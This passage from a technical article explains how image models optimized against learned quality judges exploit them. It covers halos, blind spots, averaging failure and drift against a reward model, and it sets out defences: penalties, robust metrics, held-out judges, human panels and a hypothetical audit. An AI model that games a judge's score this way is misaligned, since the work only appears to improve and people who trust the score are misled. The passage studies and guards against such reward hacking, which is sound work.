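A stronger penalty slows the drift towards the false answer, but no value of β makes that answer rarer than it was at the start. If the judge has a blind spot and scores the true and false answers equally, the penalty preserves the starting model's error rate. The penalty depends only on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on whether the answer is true, so it would hold back a real improvement just as strongly as a drift towards error. In Tamber and colleagues' experiment with the ordinary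 reward model, doubling β from 0.01 to 0.02 reduced the trained model's win rate against the untrained one from 55.5% to 52.5%.

Early stopping has a similar effect, but the judge's own score keeps rising, so it doesn't show when to stop. Neither method fixes averaging failure, though a penalty can help preserve realism if the starting model already produces realistic pictures.

In image enhancement, the penalty for departing from the input photograph serves the same purpose. Zhang and colleagues shrank the input and the enhanced image by a factor of 32 in each direction before computing this penalty, so a 512-by-512-pixel image became 16 by 16. This left the optimizer free to improve fine detail, but a changed letter in the image could hardly affect the penalty.

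### Robust metrics and more accurate metrics

Randomness can make a metric harder to exploit. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) applies the same random transformations, such as shifts and colour changes, to both pictures and averages LPIPS over many draws. A finely tuned pattern then has to work under most of the transformations to keep its effect. The researchers found that this made the metric much more resistant while largely preserving its agreement with people, though each score requires many evaluations.

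*LipSim* (Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2023) introduces a certified metric. Its network's output cannot change by more than the picture does, so a small enough change to a picture provably cannot reverse a comparison. This restriction made the metric less accurate on unaltered pictures than the unrestricted one it learned from.

Such guarantees cover only tiny changes. A certificate might cover a Euclidean distance of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Brightening a 512-by-512 colour picture by one level out of 255 moves it by 3.5, seven times the certified distance. Certification therefore protects against invisible manipulation, but training usually makes much larger changes. A robust metric can still have all three main failures.

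Greater accuracy doesn't make a metric safe to optimize either. Çoğalan, Bemana and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing image quality prediction with self-supervised visual masking*, trained a small network to estimate where viewers would notice damage and used its estimates to weight the absolute error. This raised the rank correlation with human ratings on TID2013 from 0.627 to 0.863. But restoration networks trained on the weighted error alone produced worse results than those trained on a combination of weighted and plain absolute error.

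On very noisy pictures, the combination also improved LPIPS from 0.182 to 0.167 compared with plain absolute error alone, while lowering PSNR by only 0.14 dB. The weighted error may need the plain one to penalize errors in areas where the weight is near zero. Çoğalan and colleagues did not test this explanation. They compared the restored pictures by metrics and by eye, without a viewing panel.

### Held-out judges and human checks

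A held-out judge can show when to stop training and whether a repair worked, though it doesn't repair anything itself. Ba and colleagues trained an image generator only on CLIP's score for how well a picture matches its prompt, and tracked other scorers during training. The table shows changes from the untrained generator.

| Training step | CLIP (the target) | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
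| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

The HPS and HP scores would have been a reason to stop at around step 200, while ICT would have given no warning. Yet ICT predicts human choices much more accurately than HPS does. A held-out judge has to be sensitive to the particular problem that is developing, and overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that. People didn't rate these pictures, so the table can't show for certain which scorers were right.

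Automatic judges can also miss failures that are obvious to people. In Bukharin and colleagues' tests on Llama-Nemotron 70B, people confirmed 83% of the failures, but the language model Llama 405B confirmed only 24%.

The strongest checks use both held-out metrics and a human panel. When Zhang and colleagues tested their improved metric on the output of existing enhancement programs, they first used three held-out metrics with different designs and training data. All three scores rose for every program, and a panel then confirmed the improvement. The panel was necessary because one of the three metrics was MANIQA, which often gives higher scores to generated pictures with artifacts.

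A held-out judge becomes a less reliable check the more developers use it. A developer who tries 50 versions and keeps the one the judge scores highest has begun to optimize against that judge. Human checks need new pictures and, ideally, new viewers each time.

### A worked audit

Suppose a company wants to tune a photo enhancer on a new no-reference judge. It optimizes the enhancer at several strengths, meaning the weight on the judge's score relative to a penalty for changing the photograph. At each strength, it collects 400 independent choices between the enhanced photograph and the input. These results are hypothetical:

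| Strength | Judge's score | Viewers who prefer the enhanced picture | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 60 | – | – |
| 1 | 66 | 62% | None |
| 2 | 71 | 66% | None |
| 4 | 78 | 57% | Pale halos along edges |
| 8 | 86 | 34% | Strong halos |

The two curves rise together at first and separate after strength 2. With 400 choices, each percentage has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The difference between 62% and 66% could easily be chance, but the fall from 66% to 57% probably isn't. The company can use strength 2 for now.

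To find out why the judge allows halos, the engineers next add them by hand to untouched photographs, changing nothing else, and score the results. The score rises from 60 to 69 while viewers like the pictures less, so the judge over-rewards edge contrast. The engineers cap the credit for it at the level viewers liked best. If the score had stayed at 60, the judge would have had a blind spot and needed a new measurement. If it had fallen, the judge would already have been penalizing halos, but too weakly to outweigh what the enhancer gains elsewhere.

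In a repeat of the test with new photographs and viewers, 68% now prefer the enhanced picture at strength 4, but only 45% do at strength 8, where viewers complain of waxy skin. Smoothing skin by hand doesn't change the judge's score, so this is a blind spot. A cap can't fix it, so the judge needs a measurement of fine skin texture.

If viewers had instead complained of softness wherever the input lacked detail, the likely cause would have been averaging failure, and the company could have added a separate test of realism, such as an adversarial loss. A second panel should compare faces and lettering with the input, without a time limit, because a quick choice of the better-looking picture won't reveal a changed digit. If that panel finds no altered content at strength 4, the company can use that setting until the texture measurement is ready.
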